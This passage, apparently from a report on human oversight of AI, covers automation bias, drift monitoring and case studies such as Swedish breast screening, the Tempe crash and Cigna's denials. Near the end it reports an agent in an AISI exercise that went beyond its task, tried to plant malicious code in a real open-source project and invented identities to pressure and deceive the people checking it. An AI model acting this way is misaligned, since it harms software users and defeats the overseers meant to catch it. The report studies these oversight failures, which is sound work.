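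Only three of the second group's six cases contained errors, so averages over all six understate the effect of those errors. If the doctors did as well as the other group on the three cases with accurate advice, they lost about 28 points on the three with faulty advice.

Automation bias probably explains part of this loss, but the trial cannot measure how much because it had no group without AI. Accurate advice may have raised the scores of the doctors who received it, so a doctor who ignored ChatGPT might have scored below them too. The trial was also small, and its advice was wrong in half the cases, much more often than would be tolerable in a real product.

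*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared how often doctors made the same error as an AI assistant when they could and couldn't see its suggestions. Thirteen family doctors in Spain carried out 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The assistant generated diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in some, chosen at random. When the assistant was wrong and the doctors could see its suggestion, their first diagnosis matched the error in 55.8% of cases, after adjustment, compared with 38.8% when the suggestion was hidden.

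Most of the agreement would therefore probably have occurred anyway, because a case that misleads the assistant can mislead a doctor too. Counting every shared error as automation bias would greatly overstate the problem. The remaining 17 points are an estimate of how often doctors deferred to the assistant, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Overall, the doctors did better when they could see the assistant's suggestions, with the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases, compared with 62.3% without help. The research team included someone from the company that makes the assistant.

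Experience seems to offer some protection, as it did for the programmers. Sánchez describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and the most experienced 46%.

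Some reviewers approve outputs they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings on average but still accepted half of them. They may have found the recommendations plausible enough, or had no easy way to check them. Not all clinicians defer to AI, however. The same paper cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on its advice.

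Researching an AI system's answers does not always help people catch its errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and told them that it was right most of the time. After researching the answers online, participants became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. One possible explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A reviewer who expects the system to be right may search for reasons to agree with it.

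Making reviewers more suspicious also has drawbacks. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, reading arguments for both possible answers improved people's accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of doctors examining the oesophagus for early signs of cancer, participants disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it.

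### Time pressure and productivity targets

Careful checking takes time. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so five more minutes would not necessarily have turned a miss into a success. But a reviewer who must complete ten such tasks an hour has only six minutes for each, about as long as participants took when they missed the defect.

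Successful participants also spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for the others, presumably because they were reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong with it. A manager who judged programmers by their on-screen activity might mistake this for idleness and discourage it.

In preliminary interviews by the same researchers, regular AI users said they checked less when they were in a hurry. One said that when rushing, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality." Another said they accepted work without evaluating it and called this a problem of discipline, not awareness. Van Zyl cites reviews that found automation bias is more common under time pressure and also affects highly experienced practitioners. None of the experiments described here varied a deadline or a productivity target, so they do not measure the size of the effect of time pressure.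 The flight-simulator experiment offers indirect support, since people monitored well until they also had to fly.

Productivity targets can have the same effect even without a deadline, because the time that reviewing takes is easier to see than its benefits. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted automated approval completed about 25% more code changes. The most eager adopters may already have been more productive, but a manager can easily compare that figure with last month's output. Nobody has a similar figure for the accidents that careful reviewers prevented. At Gusto, a payroll software company, engineers were so tired of permission prompts that they were starting to bypass the checks entirely.

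Skipping review is sometimes reasonable. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and reading each takes 20 seconds, a user who catches every dangerous request spends about five and a half hours reading for each one stopped. That time is well spent if the command would have deleted a customer database, but not if it would have overwritten a scratch file. A target that counts only finished work doesn't reflect this difference. Reviewers who stop to read fall behind that day, while the harm from a bad approval may appear months later and affect someone else.

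## What happens to oversight when operating conditions change?

A reviewer with enough time, skill and attention can still approve a harmful output if nothing in the output reveals the harm. The commands in Anthropic's permission-prompt study were clearly dangerous as displayed. Many outputs are harder to judge because their correctness depends on the system's operating conditions, meaning the people, equipment, data, rules and surroundings involved in its use. A reviewer may not know these conditions, and the conditions may change while the outputs look the same.

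### Facts outside the output

Each output in the table is correct in one setting and harmful in another.

| Output | Correct if | Harmful if | Where the answer is | What it costs to find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standard dose of metformin, a diabetes drug | The patient's kidneys work normally | The patient's kidneys are failing | A recent blood test, perhaps at another hospital | Seconds if the hospitals share records, a phone call if not |
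| Refusal of a loan | The applicant cannot afford it | The income on file is out of date | The applicant's latest payslips | A letter and several days' wait |
| Deletion of a folder | Nobody uses the files | Another team's program reads them every night | Someone on the other team, if anyone remembers | A message and perhaps hours of waiting |

A reviewer who sees only the output would approve the dose because it is normal, the refusal because it follows the lending rules and the command because it deletes what it should. To notice when one of them is harmful, the reviewer has to suspect that a fact is missing, know who has it and have time to get it.

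In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of context in radiology. They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays. For some readings, the radiologists also saw the patient's history, including the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For some readings, they saw predictions from an AI program that used only the X-ray.

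Seeing the patient's history brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to those of five experienced chest specialists, and added about 8 seconds to a reading that otherwise took 154 seconds. Seeing the AI predictions did not improve the estimates on average, although the program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The improvement from the history suggests that a person can contribute something the program lacks, but it was small.

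The benefit of the history also depended on the benchmark. The five specialists behind the original benchmark had read the history too. When Agarwal and colleagues instead used a benchmark from radiologists who had seen only the X-ray, the benefit disappeared. Some of the 4% may therefore reflect agreement between people who had read the same notes rather than better diagnosis.

The extra 8 seconds covered only reading, because the researchers had already put the history on the screen. If the insurer with 10,000 decisions a day could do the same, it would need 88 reviewers instead of 84. If reviewers had to spend two minutes per decision finding the relevant facts, it would need 139. Much of the time that context adds depends on how an organisation stores its records, and working faster cannot make up for facts that were never recorded.

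### Qualified reviewers disagree

Missing context also makes reviewers disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed a dataset in which 186 doctors judged whether AI answers to health questions met specific criteria. At least two doctors judged each of the 29,511 cases, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them.

For 8,526 of these cases, a separate group of doctors had recorded whether anything about the question was uncertain. The judges disagreed on 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain, 13.4% where the medical knowledge was unsettled, and 28.0% where the question left out information or was ambiguously worded. Doctors apparently coped well with unsettled medical questions, provided they knew the facts of the case.

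Supplying the missing facts would reduce disagreement only slightly, since this kind of uncertainty explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences between individual doctors, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. Most disagreement was specific to the case, and some of it may be inconsistency within one person. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same borderline breast biopsies twice and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

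This limits what an organisation can learn from its reviewers. If every case has a right answer and two doctors err independently and equally often, disagreement on 22.5% of cases implies that each is wrong in about 13%. Reviewers this inconsistent could not tell the insurer whether its system's error rate was 1% or 2%, unless several of them judged each case or someone later learned the outcome. Seeding errors that experts have agreed on beforehand avoids the problem, but tests reviewers only on clear cases.

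### Three kinds of change

Even a reviewer who knows the context well may have outdated knowledge, because the system's inputs, the correct answer or the system itself can change over time.

When a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat older patients, its AI program receives data unlike the data its developers trained it on. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes an eye-scan program that worked well on images from one machine but not on those from another. The cause can be as mundane as a new laboratory test kit, to which staff at the Israeli health provider Clalit traced a shift in a model's inputs (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025, *A global log for medical AI*).

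The correct output for a given input can change over time. If a regulator withdraws a drug over safety concerns, for example, prescribing it becomes an error. Challen and colleagues point out that a program trained on old prescriptions may keep recommending the drug, because there are no past data on what should replace it. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) notes that inputs and correct outputs often change together, because a new clinical practice or coding standard can affect both the data doctors record and the definition of the outcome.

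Developers update the system itself. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) lists updates to the model, its instructions and its tools, as well as changes to the templates of the records it reads. An update can improve the system and still make reviewers' experience obsolete, because they have learned to look for the old version's mistakes.

A team at the University of California, San Francisco, studied one such update to a program that drafts clinical notes. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) compared the rheumatology department's drafts and doctors' corrections from the 60 days before and after the update. The new drafts were shorter and had a different structure, and doctors less often had to reorganise them or cut irrelevant material. Many rheumatologists also said the notes had improved. Because the team knew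 about the update in advance, the study shows that pooled corrections can reveal the effects of a change, but not how quickly a hospital would notice an unannounced one.

### Clinical models that did worse in use

The Epic sepsis model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, did much worse in a new setting. According to *Behind the mask*, an article about AI in eye medicine, the model performed strongly in its initial evaluation. In a later study by outside researchers, it raised an alert for only 843 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (33%). Of its 6,971 alerts, 12% were correct, so staff received about seven false alerts for each correct one.

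Drift may not explain all of this gap, because a first evaluation can be too favorable and two studies may define sepsis differently. More important for oversight, a reviewer who checked every alert would have noticed that most were false but learned nothing about the 1,709 patients who had no alert.

Models can also get worse while they stay in the same setting. Challen and colleagues cite a study of models that predicted acute kidney injury, in which false positives increased over time as the condition became less common. Part of this increase comes from the lower base rate, which raises the share of flags that are false even if the model performs exactly as before.

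To find such problems, Noori and colleagues developed MedLog, a standard record of each use of a medical AI model. The record includes the model's inputs, its output and, where possible, what happened to the patient. They tested MedLog in four deployments, including BEACON, a program that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland.

Doctors in Bern had noticed that BEACON often raised alarms just after a patient arrived. Records from 212 admissions confirmed that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, when doctors were already paying close attention, and the hospital stopped sending them those alarms. The records also showed that BEACON's estimate of the risk fell as a patient's last laboratory results grew older, from under 2 hours to over 22, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A doctor looking at one patient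 could not have detected this fault, because they would have seen only a reassuring score.

In New York, MedLog records covering nearly 800,000 patients showed that a program that predicts whether patients will attend appointments became less accurate in severe weather. Noori and colleagues also report that the US Food and Drug Administration has stressed that clinicians cannot feasibly oversee every output of generative AI, and they therefore consider systematic monitoring a requirement.

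### Do people notice that the advice has become unreliable?

Experiments suggest that reviewers often cannot tell when a system is facing cases it can't handle reliably, unless they find out whether its answers were right. This makes monitoring more important.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on the always-right assistant 67% of the time and on the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, but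 how often the assistant was right had no reliable effect.

Participants mostly started out trusting the assistant and lost trust only when they had evidence of its mistakes. However, the questions were deliberately chosen to be difficult, and people in a preliminary test got 47% of them right, about the same as by guessing. A specialist can often tell from the answer itself that something is wrong, so the result applies best to reviewers who face unfamiliar cases and seldom learn the outcome.

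Unfamiliar cases may even increase people's reliance on AI. In *You'd Better Stop!*, as summarised in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Chiang and Yin found that people relied on a model more when the data were unlike its training data, even though it performed worse on them. One possible reason is that such cases are unfamiliar to people too, so they have less confidence in their own judgment.

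*Warnings and Endorsements* reports experiments in which people could adjust an AI's numerical predictions. Predictions about unusual cases needed larger adjustments, but people who saw a mix of familiar and unusual cases treated the two types too similarly. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one type. Warnings on unusual cases reduced this distance by 35% on average, and warnings combined with endorsements on familiar cases reduced it by 49%.

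This is encouraging, but the warnings appeared when an input had an unusual value. They would help with a patient much older than any in the training data, but not after a regulator withdrew a drug, because every input would still look normal.

More informative displays may not solve the problem either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on AI advice that combined several types of data. It tested explanations and separate advice for each type. With both, people correctly followed or correctly overrode the AI in 66.9% of decisions, up from 61.8%. The gain came from following good advice more often, and people did not get detectably better at correcting bad advice. Overall, overrides were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. If a display mainly encourages people to follow the AI, its benefit could shrink or reverse when the AI's accuracy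 falls.

### Why one reviewer cannot see drift

Drift is hard to see even for a reviewer who is good at recognising errors. Suppose a program's error rate rises from 2% to 8%, and a reviewer checks 40 outputs a day and recognises half the errors.

| Errors that reviewers expect to find in a day | At a 2% error rate | At an 8% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 40 outputs | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 25 reviewers, 1,000 outputs | 10 | 40 |

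The error rate has quadrupled, but one reviewer could easily mistake the increase for chance. At the old rate, the reviewer would find two or more errors on about one day in sixteen, so a day with two would not seem unusual. At the new rate, they would still find one or none on just over half of all days.

If 25 reviewers pool their counts, the change is obvious within a day. They would find 20 or more errors on only about one day in 300 at the old rate, but almost every day at the new rate. A single reviewer would need 25 working days to collect the same evidence. If all 25 worked separately for that long, they would miss about 1,000 errors, compared with about 40 in the one day needed when they pool their counts.

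Drift is therefore a matter for systemic oversight, where Gaube and colleagues also place it. Reviewers contribute by recording errors in a consistent way, and someone else has to add up the records and have the authority to act on them.

However, pooling can hide a local problem. If the 25 reviewers each work in a different hospital and the error rate rises in only one, the expected total goes from 10 to 11.2, which nobody would notice. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) tested this in a simulation of several hospitals, using real images and a program that predicts how breast cancer will respond to treatment. Every method that monitored the sites separately detected drift better than central monitoring, by 1.4% to 10.3% on a score that reflects both missed drift and false alarms. An organisation needs both pooled and separate counts, although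 a small site will take longer to produce clear evidence.

Pooled counts also miss errors that reviewers do not recognise. If the program starts to make a new type of mistake that reviewers catch only one time in eight, an 8% error rate produces 80 errors a day, but the count stays at 10. This is a realistic danger because people are poor at recognising bad advice on unfamiliar cases. The count can also rise without drift, for example when a training course makes reviewers more careful.

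A fixed set of test cases offers a partial check on these problems. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends one for clinical systems in which an automated judge scores the outputs. Rerunning the cases can reveal that a known fault has returned or that the judge's behaviour has changed. But old cases cannot show that the judge is still reliable for current patients, so clinicians also need to review new cases, including some that the judge rejected.

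Finally, counting takes time, and some failures do their damage before the count is finished. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the trading firm Knight Capital, where a faulty software update in 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. A daily count would have come too late to help. An organisation facing harm this fast needs limits on what the system can do and someone who can stop it at once.

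### Taking over at the worst moment

If the work has to go on after a system is stopped, a person has to take over. Gaube and colleagues say that this requires enough awareness of the situation to transfer control safely. For the reasons Bainbridge gave, that person is usually least aware of the situation just when conditions leave the range the system can handle.

Driving simulators provide the most precise measurements. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself until an alarm signals the driver to take over, and researchers measure how long the driver takes to brake, steer or otherwise take control. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, most of them in simulators, Bo Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 108 km/h travels about 80 metres in that time. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone, and less time if they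 had already done a takeover in the same experiment.

An average takeover time can mislead designers, who must also allow for slow drivers. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency, and they took from about 2 to 26 seconds. These times suggest how long some people take when they can choose their own moment, not how quickly they would react in a crisis.

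Drivers can also take hold of the wheel before they are ready to drive well. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of the car's position in its lane. When Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers 5 seconds' warning instead of 7, they reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. An organisation that measures only how fast its overseers respond could therefore reward quick but poor responses.

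These figures do not apply directly to other work. A driver can look up and see the road, whereas a radiologist whose program has crashed must find out which scans it had already sorted and which patients cannot wait. Someone called in after a coding agent has run for 45 minutes may have to read a long record before knowing what is safe to undo. They may have more time than a driver, but they also have more to reconstruct. The simulator results do suggest that an early warning helps more than a loud one. A system can give an early warning only if it detects that it is approaching its limits, and the sepsis model and BEACON gave no such warning.

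### When several agents interact

With a group of AI agents, the person who takes over also has to work out how the agents affected each other. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures, and that the messages agents exchange may drift until people can no longer understand them. An overseer could then have a complete log and still not know what happened.

*Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) describes "failure cascades", in which linked failures spread quickly through a system and leave few chances to intervene, and "learning lag", in which an organisation's operations produce surprises faster than it can learn from them. Macrae first developed these ideas in an analysis of a fatal self-driving car collision, then applied them to medical AI in interviews with 35 developers, clinicians, managers, regulators and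 other experts. Both are plausible ways for oversight to fail, but neither Macrae nor Reid and colleagues measured how long a person needs to regain control of a group of agents.

Who can take over depends on who runs the agents. If one organisation runs them all, it can pause them all and compare their records. But if an organisation's purchasing agent deals with a supplier's sales agent, the organisation can stop only its own agent, and it may never see the instructions or updates that changed the other's behaviour. Reid and colleagues conclude that control in such cases depends increasingly on shared rules and infrastructure, which no organisation can put in place alone.

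## Where has human supervision held up at scale, and where has it failed?

Human supervision has worked well alongside AI in breast screening but failed in a test of a self-driving car, in health insurance and in a benefits office. Laboratory experiments rarely reproduce the budgets, staffing decisions and deadlines behind these results, so real deployments are a better guide to what overseers need.

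### Breast screening in Sweden

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women screened have cancer. The Swedish trial mentioned earlier, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested whether an AI program could decide which women's images needed two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

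*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10, about 7% of the total. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to switch on the marks only after reading the images without them. They could take difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

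*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next round, or within two years. The table combines figures from both publications and from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

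| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The hit rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers. With AI support, radiologists had a higher hit rate and almost the same number of false alarms, with just over half as many readings.

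The fall in interval cancers that Lund University emphasises in its announcement was a difference of 11, which could easily be chance. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it did. The evidence for the higher detection rate is statistically stronger, although 23 of the 76 additional cancers had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some of those might never have caused harm.

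The radiologists overruled the program in about 400 of the 655 examinations it labelled as extra-high risk. They had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. If the clinics had recalled every woman with a score of 10, they would have recalled 3,800 women instead of 1,110. But the trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it does not measure how much the radiologists added to what a well-adjusted program could have done alone.

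Several features of the work probably helped. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 read more than 3,500 examinations a year, and they read in dedicated sessions. They also learned from follow-up tests whether the women they recalled had cancer. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this feedback may partly explain why the gain in cancers found rose from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% over the whole trial.

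The risk scores may also have countered the low-prevalence effect. The researchers wanted radiologists to know when cancer was more likely, so that they would miss fewer cancers in high-risk examinations and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones. When a software failure left 342 examinations without an AI analysis, those examinations received standard double reading.

The trial used one AI program and one make of mammography machine, in a country that recalls few women, so the results may not apply everywhere. The reduction in radiologists' workload was also limited, because at least one radiologist still read every examination. Screening about 80% more women would bring the workload back to its original level.

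### The safety driver and the remote assistant

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the crash in detail.

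The driver's task was well defined. The car was on a fixed 11.2-mile loop, Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the driver could brake or steer at any moment. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, and concluded that this was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The margin was small, since drivers in simulators take almost 3 seconds on average to take over after an alarm.

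But the driver had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

Uber's self-driving system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and not to use emergency braking at all if it could only reduce the force of a crash, not prevent it. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radars. In the last second, only the driver could have prevented the collision.

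Uber had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Five months before the crash, Uber also stopped putting a second operator in each car. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight of its drivers as a contributing factor. When Uber resumed testing, it brought back the second operator, installed cameras that sent an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds, and let the car brake in an emergency.

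Driverless taxi companies rely partly on remote assistants. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, or roughly 34 rides for each hour an assistant is on duty. The number of vehicles on the road per assistant is lower at any moment, because some of the fleet is always parked or charging.

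By the fan-out formula, one person can handle 43 vehicles only if each runs without help for at least 42 minutes per minute of help. Nobody could watch 43 roads at once for pedestrians, and Waymo does not ask its assistants to. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the car requests advice when it is uncertain and can reject that advice. Assistants therefore do not need to react within seconds, but they are unlikely to catch an error the car does not detect. The car in Tempe would have been unlikely to request help until it was too late.

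Human supervision can also fall short when many systems need help at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a human assistant to confirm this. By Waymo's own account, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for confirmation stayed out of junctions but could still block streets, and Waymo said the delays added to congestion.

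It is unclear how well remote assistance works on ordinary days. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered questions from Senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often assistants step in. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a ratio of one assistant to 43 cars means that the cars are very capable or that the assistants are very busy. Senator Markey's office (2026) argues that cars with no safety driver need much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than cars with one.

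### Insurance claims denied in seconds

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That amounts to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with the 15,000 hours needed to spend three minutes on each claim.

The insurer Cigna used a computer system called PxDx to compare the test or procedure on each bill with the patient's diagnosis and flag bills where the two were not on its list of accepted pairs. Doctors could then sign the denials in batches without opening any patient's file. They had the training and authority to disagree, but they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too short to read a medical record.

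Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it did not stop anyone from getting care because it checked bills for common, low-cost tests that patients had already had. A wrong denial therefore left the patient with a bill, which is less serious than going without treatment. But the case is still a good example of nominal oversight, because doctors signed off on denials without time to make the medical judgment their signatures implied.

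The doctors were also unlikely to learn of their mistakes. According to ProPublica, Cigna's own documents estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so most denials would have gone unchallenged even if all of them had been wrong.

Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to go ahead. One question was whether this kind of sign-off met the promise in some insurance plans that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary.

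Since January 2025, California has barred AI tools from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment. Both laws make it harder for an insurer to defend signing denials in batches, but neither sets a minimum review time, so a regulator would have to prove that a very quick review was not a real one.

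### False fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013, partly to detect benefit fraud. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose details conflicted. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. If someone did not reply within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud. The agency could then demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collect both from wages and tax refunds.

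The agency later re-examined its fraud findings from the system's first two years. Robert Charette reported the results in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was about half as high when people took part, which suggests that they prevented some errors. However, staff may have handled different kinds of cases, and "some human involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a glance at a screen. Even with people involved, the agency wrongly accused claimants in almost 10,000 cases.

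Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two records is weak evidence of intent. An employer may have entered a wrong date, or a claimant may have misunderstood a question. An official would have had to speak to the claimant to find out. Some claimants learned they had been accused only when Michigan took their money, months after an official could have corrected the mistake. The state stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by claimants.

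### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran an exercise in which AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, powered by Anthropic's model Mythos 5, went far beyond the exercise and tried to add malicious code to a real open-source program. The agent invented identities to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes the program accepts, but the maintainer refused the change.

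Reuters (2026) later reported that the first warning came from a passer-by, Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student who was looking for projects to improve his CV. After he noticed the malicious code and posted the warning, the agent used two accounts to insist that he was wrong. He told Reuters that he began to doubt himself, but he checked his suspicion with Claude and stood by it.

Under the Dagstuhl definition, Demir was not an overseer, because nobody had assigned him to the role. The maintainer was a human in the loop, since the change could not enter the program without approval. AISI's staff were on the loop, able to stop the agents at any time, but they noticed the unsanctioned activity much later. It began on 25 July, and the security team detected it on 28 July from unusual data traffic, then ended every run within an hour. AISI accepts that it had no monitoring designed to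 watch the exercise as it ran.

One refusal is weak evidence of how often maintainers would catch such an attempt, because even reviewers who catch only one in five could have caught this one. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of the incidents and depended on people's vigilance, not on a technical barrier.

An agent can also try many projects with little effort, so maintainers who refuse most malicious changes may still leave software as a whole poorly protected. If they refused 95% of such changes, an agent that approached 100 projects would get into five on average, and the chance that all 100 would refuse is below 1%.

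### Which conditions made the difference?

Five conditions recur in these cases:

- The task is bounded, so the overseer knows what to check and has the facts to do it.
- Overseers find out quickly when they have made a mistake.
- They have protected time for checking.
- They have the authority to refuse or stop an action.
- The system stops safely, or another safeguard takes over, if nobody acts.

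| Case | Bounded task | Quick feedback | Protected time | Authority | Safe if nobody acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish breast screening | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worked |
| Tempe safety driver | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Failed |
| Cigna's doctors | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| Michigan's benefits staff | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | No | Failed |
| Open-source maintainer | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Worked, narrowly |

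Feedback in the Swedish trial counts as partial because follow-up tests showed radiologists their false alarms, but they might not hear about a missed cancer for up to two years. Cigna's arrangement counts as safe if nobody acted, because a claim couldn't be denied without a doctor's signature.

A bounded task and the authority to refuse are not enough, since the Tempe driver and Cigna's doctors had both and oversight still failed. They may still be necessary. The Michigan staff could not judge intent from the records they had, however carefully they read them, and a maintainer without the authority to refuse could only have objected.

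The safe default looks especially important because it still protects people when the human supervisor isn't paying attention. When the British research centre Thatcham Research recreated the Tempe crash on a closed course, using the same model of Volvo with its emergency braking switched on, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Leaving that braking on might have saved the woman's life even with a distracted driver.

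But a safe default did not help Cigna's patients. Nothing happened to a claim until a doctor signed it, and the doctor took only about a second to sign. Required approval protects people only if the approver has time to review the case, so the safe default and protected time depend on each other.

The open-source case fits the pattern least well. The student had no assigned role, no protected time and no authority over the program, and the agent was actively deceiving everyone who looked. Other conditions made up for this. The code was public, so a stranger could inspect it, the maintainer lost almost nothing by refusing the change, and there was only one change to argue about. If the project had received hundreds of plausible changes a week, a passing student would have been much less likely to pick the malicious one to inspect. The case shows that people can resist a deceptive agent, but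 gives little evidence of whether they could do so all day.

The table also reflects judgments made after the results were known. With only five cases and five conditions, several other explanations would fit equally well. For example, the Swedish radiologists were highly experienced specialists taking part in a trial, and the successes may owe more to skill and motivation than to working conditions. The conditions are better treated as questions to ask about a new deployment than as a formula for predicting its outcome.

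### Failures that make the news and failures that nobody sees

A list of well-known cases makes oversight look worse than it is, because failures get more attention than successes. A fatal crash leads to a federal investigation, and a wrongly accused claimant may sue, but nobody investigates when radiologists do their job properly.

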